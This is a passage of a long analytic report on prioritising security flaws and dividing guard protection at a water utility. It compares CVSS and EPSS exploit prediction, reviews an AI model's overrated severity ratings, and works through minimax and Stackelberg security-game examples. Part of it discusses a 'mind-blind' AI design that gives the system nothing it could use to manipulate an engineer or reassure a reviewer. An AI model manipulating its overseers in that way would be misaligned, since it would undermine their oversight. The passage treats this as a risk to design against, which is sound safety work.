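Planning against the worst case means asking how much damage any attacker within some limit could do, then reducing that amount. With a limit of 1,000 hours, the worst case is a loss of 100 through finding A. Fixing A reduces it to 40, while fixing B leaves it at 100, so A comes first. The utility no longer has to estimate what share of attackers can spend 1,000 hours, only decide whether to guard against one who can. (The mathematics, which game theorists call minimax, belongs to the allocation stage.)

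There is a good case that this calculation already models an adversary. It maximises the defender's loss, which is how you would describe an enemy who knows everything about your system and wants to hurt you as much as possible. In the power-grid model, it even includes a sequence of moves, in which the attacker cuts lines and the operator responds. And if the ban covers all agents, as Garrabrant and Shah preferred, an optimiser with a hostile goal looks like a fairly pure example of an agent.

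However, the calculation contains no beliefs. The imaginary attacker can't be mistaken, deceived or frightened off, and has no reason for wanting the loss. More importantly, the result doesn't predict what anyone will do. A calculated maximum loss of 100 could still be correct if real attackers stole bills, mined cryptocurrency or did nothing. An engineer does much the same calculation to find where a heavy lorry would put the most strain on a bridge, without modelling a malicious driver.

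The second argument seems right about the calculation. Finding the maximum of a function doesn't require a representation of a mind, and it gives the AI nothing that would help it manipulate an engineer or reassure a reviewer. A news story about a group that hates the controller's manufacturer wouldn't change the result, so the calculation would pass the test for a hidden model of attackers. The earlier concern about a reversed sign still applies, because the calculation identifies the worst attack, which could be used to cause damage as well as prevent it.

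But the first argument is right about the decision. Fixing A before B makes sense if an attacker capable of exploiting A might appear. If every real attacker gives up after a day, the utility has spent the month on a flaw nobody would have used and left B, the dangerous one, open. It has acted as if it expected the worst attacker, even though the AI predicted nothing. People can reasonably choose to do that for drinking water, where one successful attack would be terrible, and choose differently for billing records. They should make that choice themselves instead of leaving it implicit in a formula.

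The 1,000-hour limit is also a judgement about attackers. Lowering it to 999 hours removes A from the calculation and puts B first. CVSS has a similar but vaguer limit. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and has advanced knowledge of the system, but to score only a reasonable outcome they are confident the attacker could achieve.

### When reviewers change the ratings

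All this assumes that the AI rates severity correctly, and the evidence from Anthropic's programme is mixed. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but agreed that only 1,094, or 62.4% of those checked, were high or critical. They downgraded nearly a third of the real flaws to medium or low.

Help Net Security describes a smaller comparison by Echo, a software supply-chain security company. Echo compared the model's ratings of 27 published flaws with those of independent scorers and maintainers. By that standard, 14 of the model's ratings were wrong, 13 of them too high. The model had rated eight flaws critical, and only one of those ratings was correct.

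By November the agreement looked much better. Outside firms gave the same rating as the model for 88% of 1,868 findings. This sample includes only findings that Anthropic had entered in its public ledger, so it can't show whether the model improved after May. The errors were also unevenly spread:

| Model's rating | Findings | Firms agreed | Firms rated it lower | Firms rated it higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
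| Critical | 302 | 170 | 132 | 0 |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 | 35 | 14 |
| Medium | 404 | 367 | 2 | 35 |
| Low | 34 | 27 | 0 | 7 |

Three-quarters of the model's errors were overratings, almost entirely because of the critical ratings, which can't be too low. In the other three rows, the model underrated 56 findings and overrated 37. But the critical row matters most to someone working down the list from the top, and 44% of its ratings were too high.

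The two cases that Help Net Security explains suggest that the model overlooked how much access an attacker would already need. The model rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates other programs' tasks, as critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, because an attacker would first need control of an area of the system that already held a privileged internal credential. The model also rated a flaw in MinIO, a data-storage program, as critical, and the maintainers reduced it to medium. That attack required the most powerful credential in the system and only let the attacker read data.

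Whether an attack needs a certain credential depends on the software, and whether outsiders can get that credential depends mostly on how somebody has set it up, so neither fact is about a mind. Anthropic's explanation is that maintainers have severity rules for their projects that the model doesn't have when it rates a finding. Those rules are human-set values, or sometimes facts about how people use the software. People could give either to a mind-blind AI in writing.

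Only two of the 14 cases are explained, and some of the others may have had different causes. But the model that made these mistakes had learned from a huge amount of human writing, including a great deal about attackers, which didn't supply the missing facts. The utility is in a better position than Anthropic was because it is rating flaws in one plant that it runs. It can tell the AI which accounts exist, what each one can do and which machines accept connections from outside.

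The utility may also need to tell the AI whom it trusts. If exploiting a flaw requires the plant manager's password, the flaw's severity depends on whether the manager might misuse the password or give it away. Misuse depends on the manager's goals, and the utility can handle it as MulVAL does, with a line stating which account holders could be malicious. It is harder to state in one line how easily someone could fool the manager into giving the password away.

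## Severity scores compared with predictions of exploitation

CVSS base scores rate how much damage a flaw could do, without using any records of attacks. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) predicts whether anyone will exploit the flaw. Both are free and cover most published flaws, so they provide the best-measured comparison between ranking flaws with and without knowledge of attackers.

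### How EPSS makes a prediction

FIRST, which also maintains CVSS, publishes a daily EPSS score for flaws in the CVE catalogue. The score estimates the probability that someone will observe an attack using the flaw within the next 30 days. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) reports that the training data comes from a few security monitoring companies, whose sensors on customers' networks record attempts to exploit known flaws. The EPSS model learns which features of a flaw tend to go with such attempts. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) lists some of these features: the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS ratings, mentions online and published attack code.

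The first version used only 16 variables so that it could run in a spreadsheet. The third, from 2023, used about 1,500. DShield describes the model as gradient-boosted, which means it consists of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before.

EPSS therefore takes account of attackers' behavior, but only through statistics of past attacks. Because CVSS ratings are among its inputs, comparing CVSS with EPSS means comparing severity alone with severity plus many other factors.

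### The developers' comparison

EPSS's developers use three measures for any rule that selects flaws to fix:

- effort = flaws selected / all flaws
- coverage = exploited flaws selected / all exploited flaws
- efficiency = exploited flaws selected / flaws selected

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, from the company that develops the model, applied them in March 2025 to about 239,000 flaws with CVSS scores. Fixing everything rated 7 or above took 50.7% effort, for 74.6% coverage and about 6% efficiency. EPSS reached roughly the same coverage with 6% effort and 47% efficiency. In approximate counts, since the percentages are rounded:

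| Rule | Flaws to fix | Exploited in the next 30 days | Not exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or above | 121,000 | 7,300 | 114,000 |
| EPSS | 14,300 | 6,700 | 7,600 |

A team following CVSS would fix about 17 flaws for each one that attackers used, while a team following EPSS would fix about two. The percentages imply that attackers used between 9,000 and 10,000 flaws, or about 4% of the total. Picking flaws at random would therefore have an efficiency of 4%, so CVSS was only about 1.5 times as efficient as chance.

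EPSS version 5 followed in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.025.

The developers made all of these measurements, and Empirical Security sells support for the model. The developers count a flaw as exploited only when their data sources record an attack, and EPSS was trained on the same kind of data. If attackers use a flaw where there are no sensors, the flaw counts as unexploited and a low EPSS score counts as correct.

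### Lists of flaws that attackers have used

Independent tests need another record of attacks, and most use the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, or KEV. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, started it in November 2021 with a directive that required federal agencies to fix every listed flaw by a deadline. *KEVology*, by Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, gives four conditions for an entry. The flaw must have a CVE number, a reasonable remedy must exist, CISA must have evidence of exploitation, and the flaw must matter to federal civilian agencies or related interests such as critical infrastructure. The catalogue had 1,488 entries in January 2026.

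So the catalogue's entries are reliable, but it is far from complete. BlackLotus, a flaw in Windows, was still missing at that time because it had no straightforward remedy. VulnCheck keeps a wider list, which had 4,599 entries according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers used 61 newly exploited flaws against the company's decoy machines in the first half of 2026, and that CISA had listed only 12 of them.

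Mell and Spring's paper, which NIST published in May 2025, proposes a way to estimate what such lists miss. EPSS does not take past exploitation as an input, so its scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used. The proposal, called likely exploited vulnerabilities (LEV), works backwards from a flaw's old scores. If these were p₁, p₂, …, pₙ in successive 30-day periods, and the periods were independent, the chance that someone exploited it at least once would be

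1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

A flaw that scored 5% in each of 12 periods would have a 46% chance of having already been exploited. Mell and Spring suggest ranking each flaw by the highest of three numbers: its EPSS score, its LEV, and 1 if it is on a KEV list.

"Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities", the NIST paper that proposed LEV, says the metric's margin of error is unknown because testing it would require exploitation data that isn't public. LEV is calculated from EPSS scores, so it also underestimates any flaw that EPSS underestimates. One iPhone flaw in the KEV catalogue had an EPSS score of 0.00047 in January 2026. Two years of such scores would give it an LEV of about 1%, even though CISA knows that someone exploited it.

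CISA now considers more than past attacks when it sets the urgency of a fix. Its June directive (CISA, 2026) uses four factors: whether the machine is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker could automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack would give. Only KEV status depends on what attackers have done. An AI that does not model minds could work out the other three.

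### Independent tests

Koscinski and colleagues studied 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024, 13 of which were in KEV. Of those 13, 12 had CVSS scores of 7 or above. Nine had EPSS scores below 0.1, three had not yet been scored by EPSS, and only one had a high score, between 0.7 and 0.8. They also examined the 1,226 flaws then in KEV. Only 19.9% had reached an EPSS score of 0.5 in monthly snapshots before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no earlier score. They concluded that EPSS underperforms as a predictive tool.

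The two lists behind this poor result for EPSS were of very different lengths. More than half of the 600 flaws had a CVSS score of at least 7, while only four were in the top three occupied bands of EPSS scores. One of those four was in KEV, an efficiency of 25%, compared with less than 4% for CVSS. The study does show that a team that acts only on EPSS scores of 0.5 or more will miss most of the exploited flaws. An EPSS score of 0.05 can still put a flaw near the top of a ranking, because most flaws score far lower.

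The missing scores are a more serious criticism. SCADA StrangeLove's *EPSS, KEV, and the Joy of Predicting the Past* (2025) found the same problem. Of the 245 flaws that CISA added to KEV in 2025, only about 83% had an EPSS score when a defender would have had to decide.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, compared the two systems more fairly by using lists of equal length. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as of 30 days after publication, took the top 5% under each system, and counted how many of those flaws CISA added to KEV over the next 180 days.

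| Flaws published | List length | Later added to KEV | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 1,919 | 40 | 16 | 5 (3 to 9) |
| January to March 2026 | 758 | 11 | 3 | 4 (1 to 5) |

The ranges come from ties. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws had a CVSS score of exactly 9.8, but only 1,678 places on the list remained for them. The tie-breaking rule, which in this study was publication date, therefore decided almost 90% of the list. Across both groups, EPSS caught 19 of 51 and CVSS caught 9. That is an advantage of about two to one for EPSS, smaller than the eightfold reduction in effort that its developers found. With the luckiest possible tie-breaking, CVSS would have caught 14. The 2026 result alone rests on too few flaws to show much.

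Both systems missed more than half of the flaws in each group. EPSS's efficiency in 2025 was 0.83%, compared with 47% in the developers' test. Most of that difference comes from what counts as exploited. The developers' sensors recorded attacks on about 4% of all flaws, while CISA later listed about 0.1% of those in the study. All EPSS scores came from version 4, so the study doesn't test the improvement the developers report for version 5.

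### What the gap measures

CVSS was a weak baseline because it isn't meant to measure exploitation, as Empirical Security's *EPSS* acknowledges. A design whose AI does not model minds would instead rank vulnerabilities by asset values and attack paths. No published study seems to have tested such a ranking against EPSS on real attacks.

In *Orchestrated Vulnerability Management for Heterogeneous Networks*, Lopes, Moura and Marinheiro (2026) combined CVSS and EPSS with facts about each device, such as its importance and exposure. On their test network, this reduced the number of flaws needing immediate action by about 75% without missing any that attackers were known to have exploited. The result suggests that these facts about devices help a lot, but it doesn't show how well they would work without EPSS.

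Coverage and efficiency also count every exploited flaw equally. Suppose one list includes three flaws in the utility's billing portal, each of which would cause a loss of 10, and another includes a single flaw that would let an attacker reach the chlorine controller and cause a loss of 100. The first list has three times the coverage but prevents less than a third as much loss. Such a case is plausible because a third of the flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026 were in software for managing websites, so a ranking can do well on these measures by identifying exploited flaws in that software.

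The label "exploited" also covers attacks of very different scale. EPSS estimates the chance that someone will record an attack somewhere, not the chance of an attack on this utility. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of all known exploited flaws never turned up in more than 0.02% of organisations. Even if attackers were certain to use such a flaw, a randomly chosen organisation would have at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of being affected. EPSS is therefore only a rough substitute for the missing threat term in the risk formula.

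EPSS scores are least reliable for the attacker the utility fears most. In January 2026, the ten flaws in KEV with the lowest EPSS scores were all in Apple devices. Beardsley explains that attacks on iPhones are usually highly targeted and aimed at people such as journalists and civil rights activists, so most owners needn't worry about them. But the low scores are badly wrong for a journalist whom a government wants to spy on. The utility would be in the same position if someone set out to poison its water.

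Finally, EPSS can score only flaws that are in the catalogue. The flaw in the chlorine controller has no CVE number, public description or history, and neither will most of the flaws the AI finds in the utility's own systems. The catalogue also lacks some public flaws. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 CVE numbers that appeared in public advisories but had no record in the catalogue.

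### Whether cheap exploits erode the advantage

EPSS saves effort because attackers use so few flaws. If they exploit a fraction *q* of all flaws, even a perfect prediction requires an effort of at least *q* times the target coverage. With *q* at 4% and coverage at 75%, the minimum is 3% of all flaws. If AI made exploits easier to build and *q* rose to 40%, the minimum would be 30%. Predicting attackers would then save much less work compared with fixing everything that looks severe.

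So far *q* seems to be falling. According to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), FIRST's June 2026 update put disclosures more than 46% above forecast, while the number of flaws that attackers had used or were likely to use stayed largely flat. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) gives the underlying figures of 20,293 flaws published from January to April, against a forecast of 13,873. Most of the excess came from GitHub and VulnCheck, which had begun cataloguing many more flaws, including old ones.

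The 46% increase depends on the baseline. Gamblin compares a new projection of about 66,000 CVEs for the year with an original projection of 43,757, but *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) gives FIRST's median forecast in February as 59,427. The increase from that forecast would be about 11%.

Treating the flat line as evidence is also partly circular, because Gamblin counts a flaw as needing action if it is in KEV or has an EPSS score above 10%. If AI let attackers exploit kinds of flaw they used to ignore, EPSS, which is trained on their earlier behaviour, might keep giving those flaws low scores, and the line would stay flat for a while despite the change.

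VulnCheck's data, which doesn't depend on EPSS, supports the same conclusion. Its list of exploited flaws grew by 495 in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. The ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. But attackers often first exploit a flaw months or years after its publication, so these figures will rise.

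VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Yet the share of these flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%, and the number exploited within 31 days stayed at about 200. The median therefore probably fell because attackers took two or three months instead of four or more, not because they exploited more flaws in the first few weeks.

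Data from the second half of the year is more worrying. At the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports from Google's research that half of the flaws found by AI let an attacker run code remotely. The security company Rapid7 put the average time to exploitation of high-severity flaws at three days for the third quarter. Pogorelec (2026) covers the company's findings in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*.

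Rapid7's three-day average for high-severity flaws and VulnCheck's 80-day median can both be right, because VulnCheck's figure includes flaws that were already years old when attackers first used them. Townsend (2026) reports in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* that AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked, so it may not be the main cause of the speed of exploitation. The number of exploited flaws has not kept up with disclosures, which Empirical Security says have more than tripled this year.

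Faster exploitation hurts prediction even if *q* stays low, because EPSS's evidence takes time to build up. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe one flaw whose EPSS score rose from 0.035 a week after publication to 0.638 after 30 days. CISA had listed 92 flaws from their 2025 group by day 30 and added only 40 in the following 180 days. Their main comparison used rankings made on day 30, which was too late for the first 92, so it left out about 70% of these flaws. EPSS and CVSS rankings made on day 7 each caught 10 of the 22 flaws that CISA listed between days 8 and 30.

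Patching is slower still. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. A defender that slow needs to start patching before there is any evidence of attacks. The mind-blind design makes this possible because it can rank a flaw in the utility's own systems the day it is found.

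## Allocating limited protection with and without knowledge of the attacker

The utility can repair a flaw in its software, but nobody can make a pumping station impossible to break into. The utility also has more sites than its guards, patrols and inspections can cover at once. Ranking the sites isn't enough to decide how to divide this protection, because if the top site gets all of it, an attacker can go to the next one.

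Suppose a successful attack would cause the utility a loss of 10 at its treatment works, 6 at its pumping station and 2 at its storage yard. The utility has one night guard, who picks a site each night at random, with fixed probabilities. An attack fails if the guard is there and succeeds otherwise. Attackers can watch long enough to learn the probabilities, but they don't know where the guard will be tonight. If the guard picks site *i* with probability cᵢ, an attack there causes an average loss of Lᵢ(1 − cᵢ), where Lᵢ is the loss from a successful attack.

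### Limiting the worst loss

Worst-case allocation, or minimax, chooses the shares that make the largest of these losses as small as possible:

min over c of [ max over i of Lᵢ(1 − cᵢ) ], with c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 1.

An attacker who wants to do the most damage goes wherever the average loss is largest, so the guard's time should shift towards that site until another is equally bad. If the treatment works and the pumping station both have an average loss of *v*, then c₁ = 1 − v/10 and c₂ = 1 − v/6. With no time at the yard, these add up to 1, so

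2 − v(1/10 + 1/6) = 1, which gives v = 3.75.

The split is therefore (0.625, 0.375, 0). The yard gets nothing because it would lose only 2 even with no guard.

Whatever attackers want, they can't make the utility lose more than 3.75 on average, though a single successful attack on the treatment works still causes a loss of 10. The calculation uses only the managers' values and the effect of the guard, so an AI that does not model minds can do it. It applies the same principle as the power-grid models used to choose which lines to protect. *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) extends this principle to several kinds of resource that work better at some sites than at others.

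### Attackers who react

Now suppose the only attackers are copper thieves, who value the treatment works at 2, the pumping station at 9 and the yard at 3. A thief picks the site with the highest value after allowing for the chance of meeting the guard.

Suppose the utility used the risk formula from the first section, with last year's attacks as its estimate of threat. If thieves raided the pumping station last year, the utility posts the guard there every night. This year the thieves go to the yard instead, and the utility loses 2. It then moves the guard to the yard, the thieves return to the pumping station, and it loses 6. The average loss is 4 per attack, slightly more than if the utility had ignored the attackers, even though its data on them was good.

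Cox criticised the formula partly because the threat to a site changes with what the defender does. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* reports that Cox recommended two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence.

The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) made a similar complaint about the US government's 2006 assessment of biological attacks. The assessment had assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices, as an engineer assigns a failure rate to a pump, and the committee objected that this failed to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries. The committee also found that statistical mistakes had corrupted the results and that the models were far more detailed than the data could support, so modelling terrorists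 better would not have been enough to fix the assessment.

This criticism applies to attack statistics that a defender treats as fixed, but not to worst-case allocation, which already accounts for the attacker's response to the guard.

### Committing first

The Stackelberg security game is the two-level model that security researchers use most. The defender commits to a share of protection for each site, and the attacker observes these shares and attacks the site that offers the attacker the most.

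Thieves value the treatment works at only 2, so the utility can leave it unguarded as long as another site offers them more. The guard's time then goes to the pumping station and the yard, where thieves gain 9(1 − c₂) and 3(1 − c₃). These gains should be equal, since otherwise the utility could make the more tempting site safer by moving the guard. With c₂ + c₃ = 1,

9c₃ = 3(1 − c₃), so c₃ = 0.25 and c₂ = 0.75.

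Thieves gain 2.25 at either the pumping station or the yard, compared with 2 at the treatment works. The utility loses 1.5 whichever of the two they choose (6 × 0.25 at the pumping station, 2 × 0.75 at the yard). Knowing what the thieves want has cut the loss from 3.75 to 1.5.

However, the most valuable site now has no guard. If the attacker turns out to want the greatest damage, the utility loses 10. Let *p* be the probability that the belief about thieves is right. The informed split does better than the worst-case split only if

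1.5p + 10(1 − p) < 3.75, which means p > 6.25/8.5 ≈ 0.74.

So the motive model has to be right about 74% of the time to be worth using. The worst-case split loses 3.75 in either case, because thieves facing it would raid the pumping station. The threshold falls to 34% if the alternative to a thief is a vandal who picks a site at random, since the informed split loses 4.33 to the vandal and the worst-case split loses 3.17.

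The informed split is also fragile when the utility has correctly identified the kind of attacker. If thieves valued the treatment works at 2.3 instead of 2, they would attack it, and the loss would rise from 1.5 to 10. Even if the values were exactly right, a cautious thief might prefer a certain 2 at the unguarded treatment works to a one-in-four chance of 9. *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, by Qian, Haskell and Tambe, cites evidence that terrorist groups are averse to risk in this way, and develops a defence against attackers whose degree of caution is unknown.

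### Whose values determine the protection

Two US security agencies have used Stackelberg games. The ARMOR system scheduled checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS assigned air marshals to flights. Both relied on the assumption that attackers would study the defences first, which some attackers may not do.

If neither side can see the other's choice, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side would gain by changing alone. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, worked out when a defender needs to know which of the two games it is playing. They considered games in which guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, and proved two main results:

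- The defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimise the most the attacker can gain.
- Every Stackelberg strategy is one of these, provided that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of the group.

When the condition holds, the defender can use the Stackelberg strategy without knowing whether attackers are watching. The airport patrols meet the condition, but air marshals don't, because they have to fly back as well as out. The results can also fail if an attacker can hit several targets at once.

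Korzhyk and colleagues call these strategies minimax too, but the strategies minimise the attacker's largest gain, whereas worst-case allocation minimises the defender's largest loss. The two approaches give the same answer if the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, but otherwise their answers can differ greatly.

The attacker's largest gain doesn't depend on the defender's values. If the managers raised the value of the treatment works from 10 to 1,000, the best split against copper thieves would still be (0, 0.75, 0.25). In the game without surveillance, the managers' values affect only what the thieves do. The thieves would choose the pumping station a quarter of the time and the yard three-quarters of the time, because the utility would then gain nothing by moving the guard between the two sites (6 × 1/4 = 2 × 3/4).

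This is awkward for a design that starts by asking people what is valuable. Once the utility relies entirely on a model of the attacker's motives, the managers' careful judgement about drinking water may no longer affect where the guard goes. Worst-case allocation still uses their values to place the guard.

### People who don't choose perfectly

These calculations also assume that attackers always choose the best site for their purposes. *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) tested that assumption with an online game based on Los Angeles airport. Players chose one of eight gates, three of which had guards behind them. For each gate, they could see the reward if it was unguarded, the penalty if it was guarded, and the probability that it was guarded. The researchers tried ten guard strategies on each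 of seven sets of payoffs, with 80 to 91 paid players for every combination.

The most successful strategies assumed a quantal response, meaning that people choose better options more often but not always. The probability of attacking target *i* is

qᵢ = e^(λUᵢ) / Σₖ e^(λUₖ),

where Uᵢ is the attacker's average gain at that target. If λ is 0, the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches the best choice. Yang and colleagues used values of 0.55 and 0.76, which they had estimated from people's earlier choices.

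The quantal-response strategies did significantly better on average than worst-case allocation on all seven sets of payoffs. On six of the seven, they also beat a strategy that assumed perfect attackers. Worst-case allocation generally had the smallest spread of results and, as expected, did best against the most damaging individual player.

If the copper thieves choose imperfectly, with λ at 0.76, 29% of them would attack the treatment works, because a gain of 2 is hardly worse than 2.25. The average loss would be 3.99 with the informed split and 3.54 with the worst-case split. Guarding the treatment works on 36% of nights and the pumping station on the rest would reduce it to 2.56. In this case, a motive model that assumes perfect choices does worse than no motive model, and a more realistic one does better than either.

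Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, tried to get the benefit without modelling how people choose. Their method, MATCH, starts from the attacker's best choice and limits the damage from any other choice:

extra loss to the defender ≤ β × gain that the attacker gives up.

MATCH limits the defender's extra loss, when an attacker picks a target that is not the attacker's best, to β times what the attacker gives up. Setting β to 0 gives the same guarantee as worst-case allocation, and a very large β gives the Stackelberg solution. The informed split far exceeds this limit, since a thief who goes to the treatment works gives up 0.25 and adds 8.5 to the utility's loss. In a study with 363 players, MATCH with β set to 1 did at least as well as a quantal-response strategy in more than 90% of 104 settings.

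Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replied with a better model of the attacker. It replaces the average gain in the quantal-response formula with a weighted sum of the guard's probability, the reward and the penalty. They fitted the weights to the choices of 33 people and compared the resulting strategy with MATCH on 22 sets of payoffs:

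| Players | Model significantly better | No significant difference | MATCH significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid online players | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| 27 current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Paid online players, 24 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| The same, with weights refitted to 388 choices | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Modelling attackers helped in every comparison, though less against the intelligence experts, who are probably closer to the attackers a utility should worry about.

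But in all these experiments the researchers set the rewards, so the defender knew exactly what each target was worth to the players. MATCH also uses those rewards. The results are good evidence that modeling how people choose helps once you know what they want. They provide very little evidence about how to find that out, which is the harder problem. Of the methods tested, only worst-case allocation would still work without that information.

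### Learning from attacks

A defender could learn about attackers from their attacks, but what it learns early can be misleading. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues asked people to play poachers in a park with 25 squares and nine rangers. The same people played five rounds, which took a little over two weeks on average. The rangers used worst-case allocation in the first round. After that, the researchers fitted a model of the poachers to the earlier rounds and used it to plan the next patrols.

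In the second round, every model except SHARP, which Kar and colleagues developed, did significantly worse than worst-case allocation. On one map, the rangers' average score was −5.26 with one of these models and −0.18 with worst-case allocation. Kar and colleagues attribute the poor results to the limited range of patrol probabilities that poachers had seen in the first round, not to the amount of data. The models had to extrapolate from that range to predict how poachers would react to other probabilities. Only one of the older models made up its early losses within five rounds, and only on one map. SHARP did better than worst-case allocation from the second round onwards. It gives less weight to early data, and it uses all poachers' past successes and failures at each kind of square to estimate how attractive similar squares would be.

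A small utility might wait decades for five rounds of attacks. Real poaching provides far more data, and the best-known system that uses it is PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), PAWS combines a model that predicts poaching with a game-theoretic planner for ranger patrols and a more detailed planner that accounts for terrain.

Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, tested the predictions in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. Their model learned from years of patrol records how the risk of poaching varied with factors such as rivers, roads, villages, animal numbers and earlier patrols. It does not need to represent a poacher's beliefs, so in the terms of the ranking section it uses statistics of past attacks. A square with no recorded snares may be one where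 rangers hadn't looked hard, so the researchers trained parts of the model on data that left out negative records from lightly patrolled squares.

They then chose areas that rangers had rarely patrolled and sorted them by predicted risk, without telling the rangers which were which. The table gives the number of squares where rangers found poaching, out of those they patrolled:

| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
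|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, November to December 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Uganda, January to March 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Cambodia, December 2018 to January 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Cambodia, February to March 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | 0 |

The differences were statistically significant in both countries, but the Cambodian results are more convincing. In Uganda, rangers walked further in the high-risk squares, apparently because they too could tell where they were likely to find poaching. For every 100 kilometres patrolled in each risk group, they found poaching in about 9 high-risk squares, 10 medium-risk squares and 5 low-risk squares, so the high-risk group had no advantage over the medium-risk one. This measure slightly understates the model's performance, because a square counts only once however far rangers walk in it. In Cambodia, rangers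 spread their patrols more evenly. The same calculation gives 12 high-risk squares and 4 medium-risk ones, and rangers found no poaching in 173 kilometres of low-risk patrols.

Rangers in Cambodia also removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with their usual 200 or 300. That comparison has no control group, and snares may have built up in areas that earlier patrols neglected.

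An earlier trial in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park also supports the predictions. Gholami et al. (2017), in *Taking It for a Test Drive*, reported that rangers found more snares and snared animals where the model had predicted more snaring. However, Xu and colleagues note that only 9% of the areas in that trial were high-risk. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025) describes planned trials in Uganda and Nigeria that would keep patrol effort similar across risk groups and count snares per kilometre, which should make the results clearer.

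These trials tested whether PAWS could predict where rangers would find snares. They didn't test whether its patrols reduced poaching or worked better than worst-case allocation. Copper thieves at the utility might leave enough of a record for this kind of prediction, but someone who wants to poison the water probably won't.

### Hedging

The utility can choose the split with the lowest expected loss, given its confidence *p* that the attacker is a thief rather than someone who wants the greatest damage. If *p* is below 62.5%, the worst-case split is best, and if it is above about 87%, the informed split is best. In between, the best split guards the treatment works on a third of nights and the pumping station on two-thirds. At the 74% break-even point, where the worst-case and informed splits both lose 3.75 on average, this compromise loses about 3.2.

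Adversarial risk analysis extends this approach to many possible attackers. The defender assigns probabilities to what attackers might value and believe, predicts how each possible attacker would respond to a given defence, and chooses the defence with the lowest expected loss. Suppose the utility is sure that it faces thieves but thinks they might value the treatment works at anything from 1 to 3, with every value equally likely. The average is still 2, but the informed split now has an expected loss of 4.69, because 37.5% of the possible thieves would target the treatment works. A defender who accounts for this uncertainty would choose the split (0.143, 0.714, 0.143), which keeps all the possible thieves away from the treatment works and reduces the expected loss to 1.71.

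Regret-based methods avoid probabilities. Regret is how much more the defender loses than it would have lost if it had known which attacker was coming. The worst-case split has a regret of 2.25 if the attacker is a thief (3.75 − 1.5), and the informed split has a regret of 6.25 if the attacker wants the greatest damage (10 − 3.75). Guarding the treatment works on 48.4% of nights and the pumping station on the rest keeps the regret to 1.41 against either attacker.

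Here are all the splits, from the least trust in the motive model to the most:

| Method | Split | Loss to thieves | Loss to an attacker who wants the greatest damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | (0.625, 0.375, 0) | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Smallest regret | (0.484, 0.516, 0) | 2.91 | 5.16 |
| MATCH with β = 1 | (0.444, 0.556, 0) | 2.67 | 5.56 |
| Lowest expected loss, *p* from 62.5% to 87% | (0.333, 0.667, 0) | 2.00 | 6.67 |
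| Thieves with an uncertain value for the treatment works | (0.143, 0.714, 0.143) | 1.71 | 8.57 |
| Fully informed | (0, 0.75, 0.25) | 1.50 | 10.00 |

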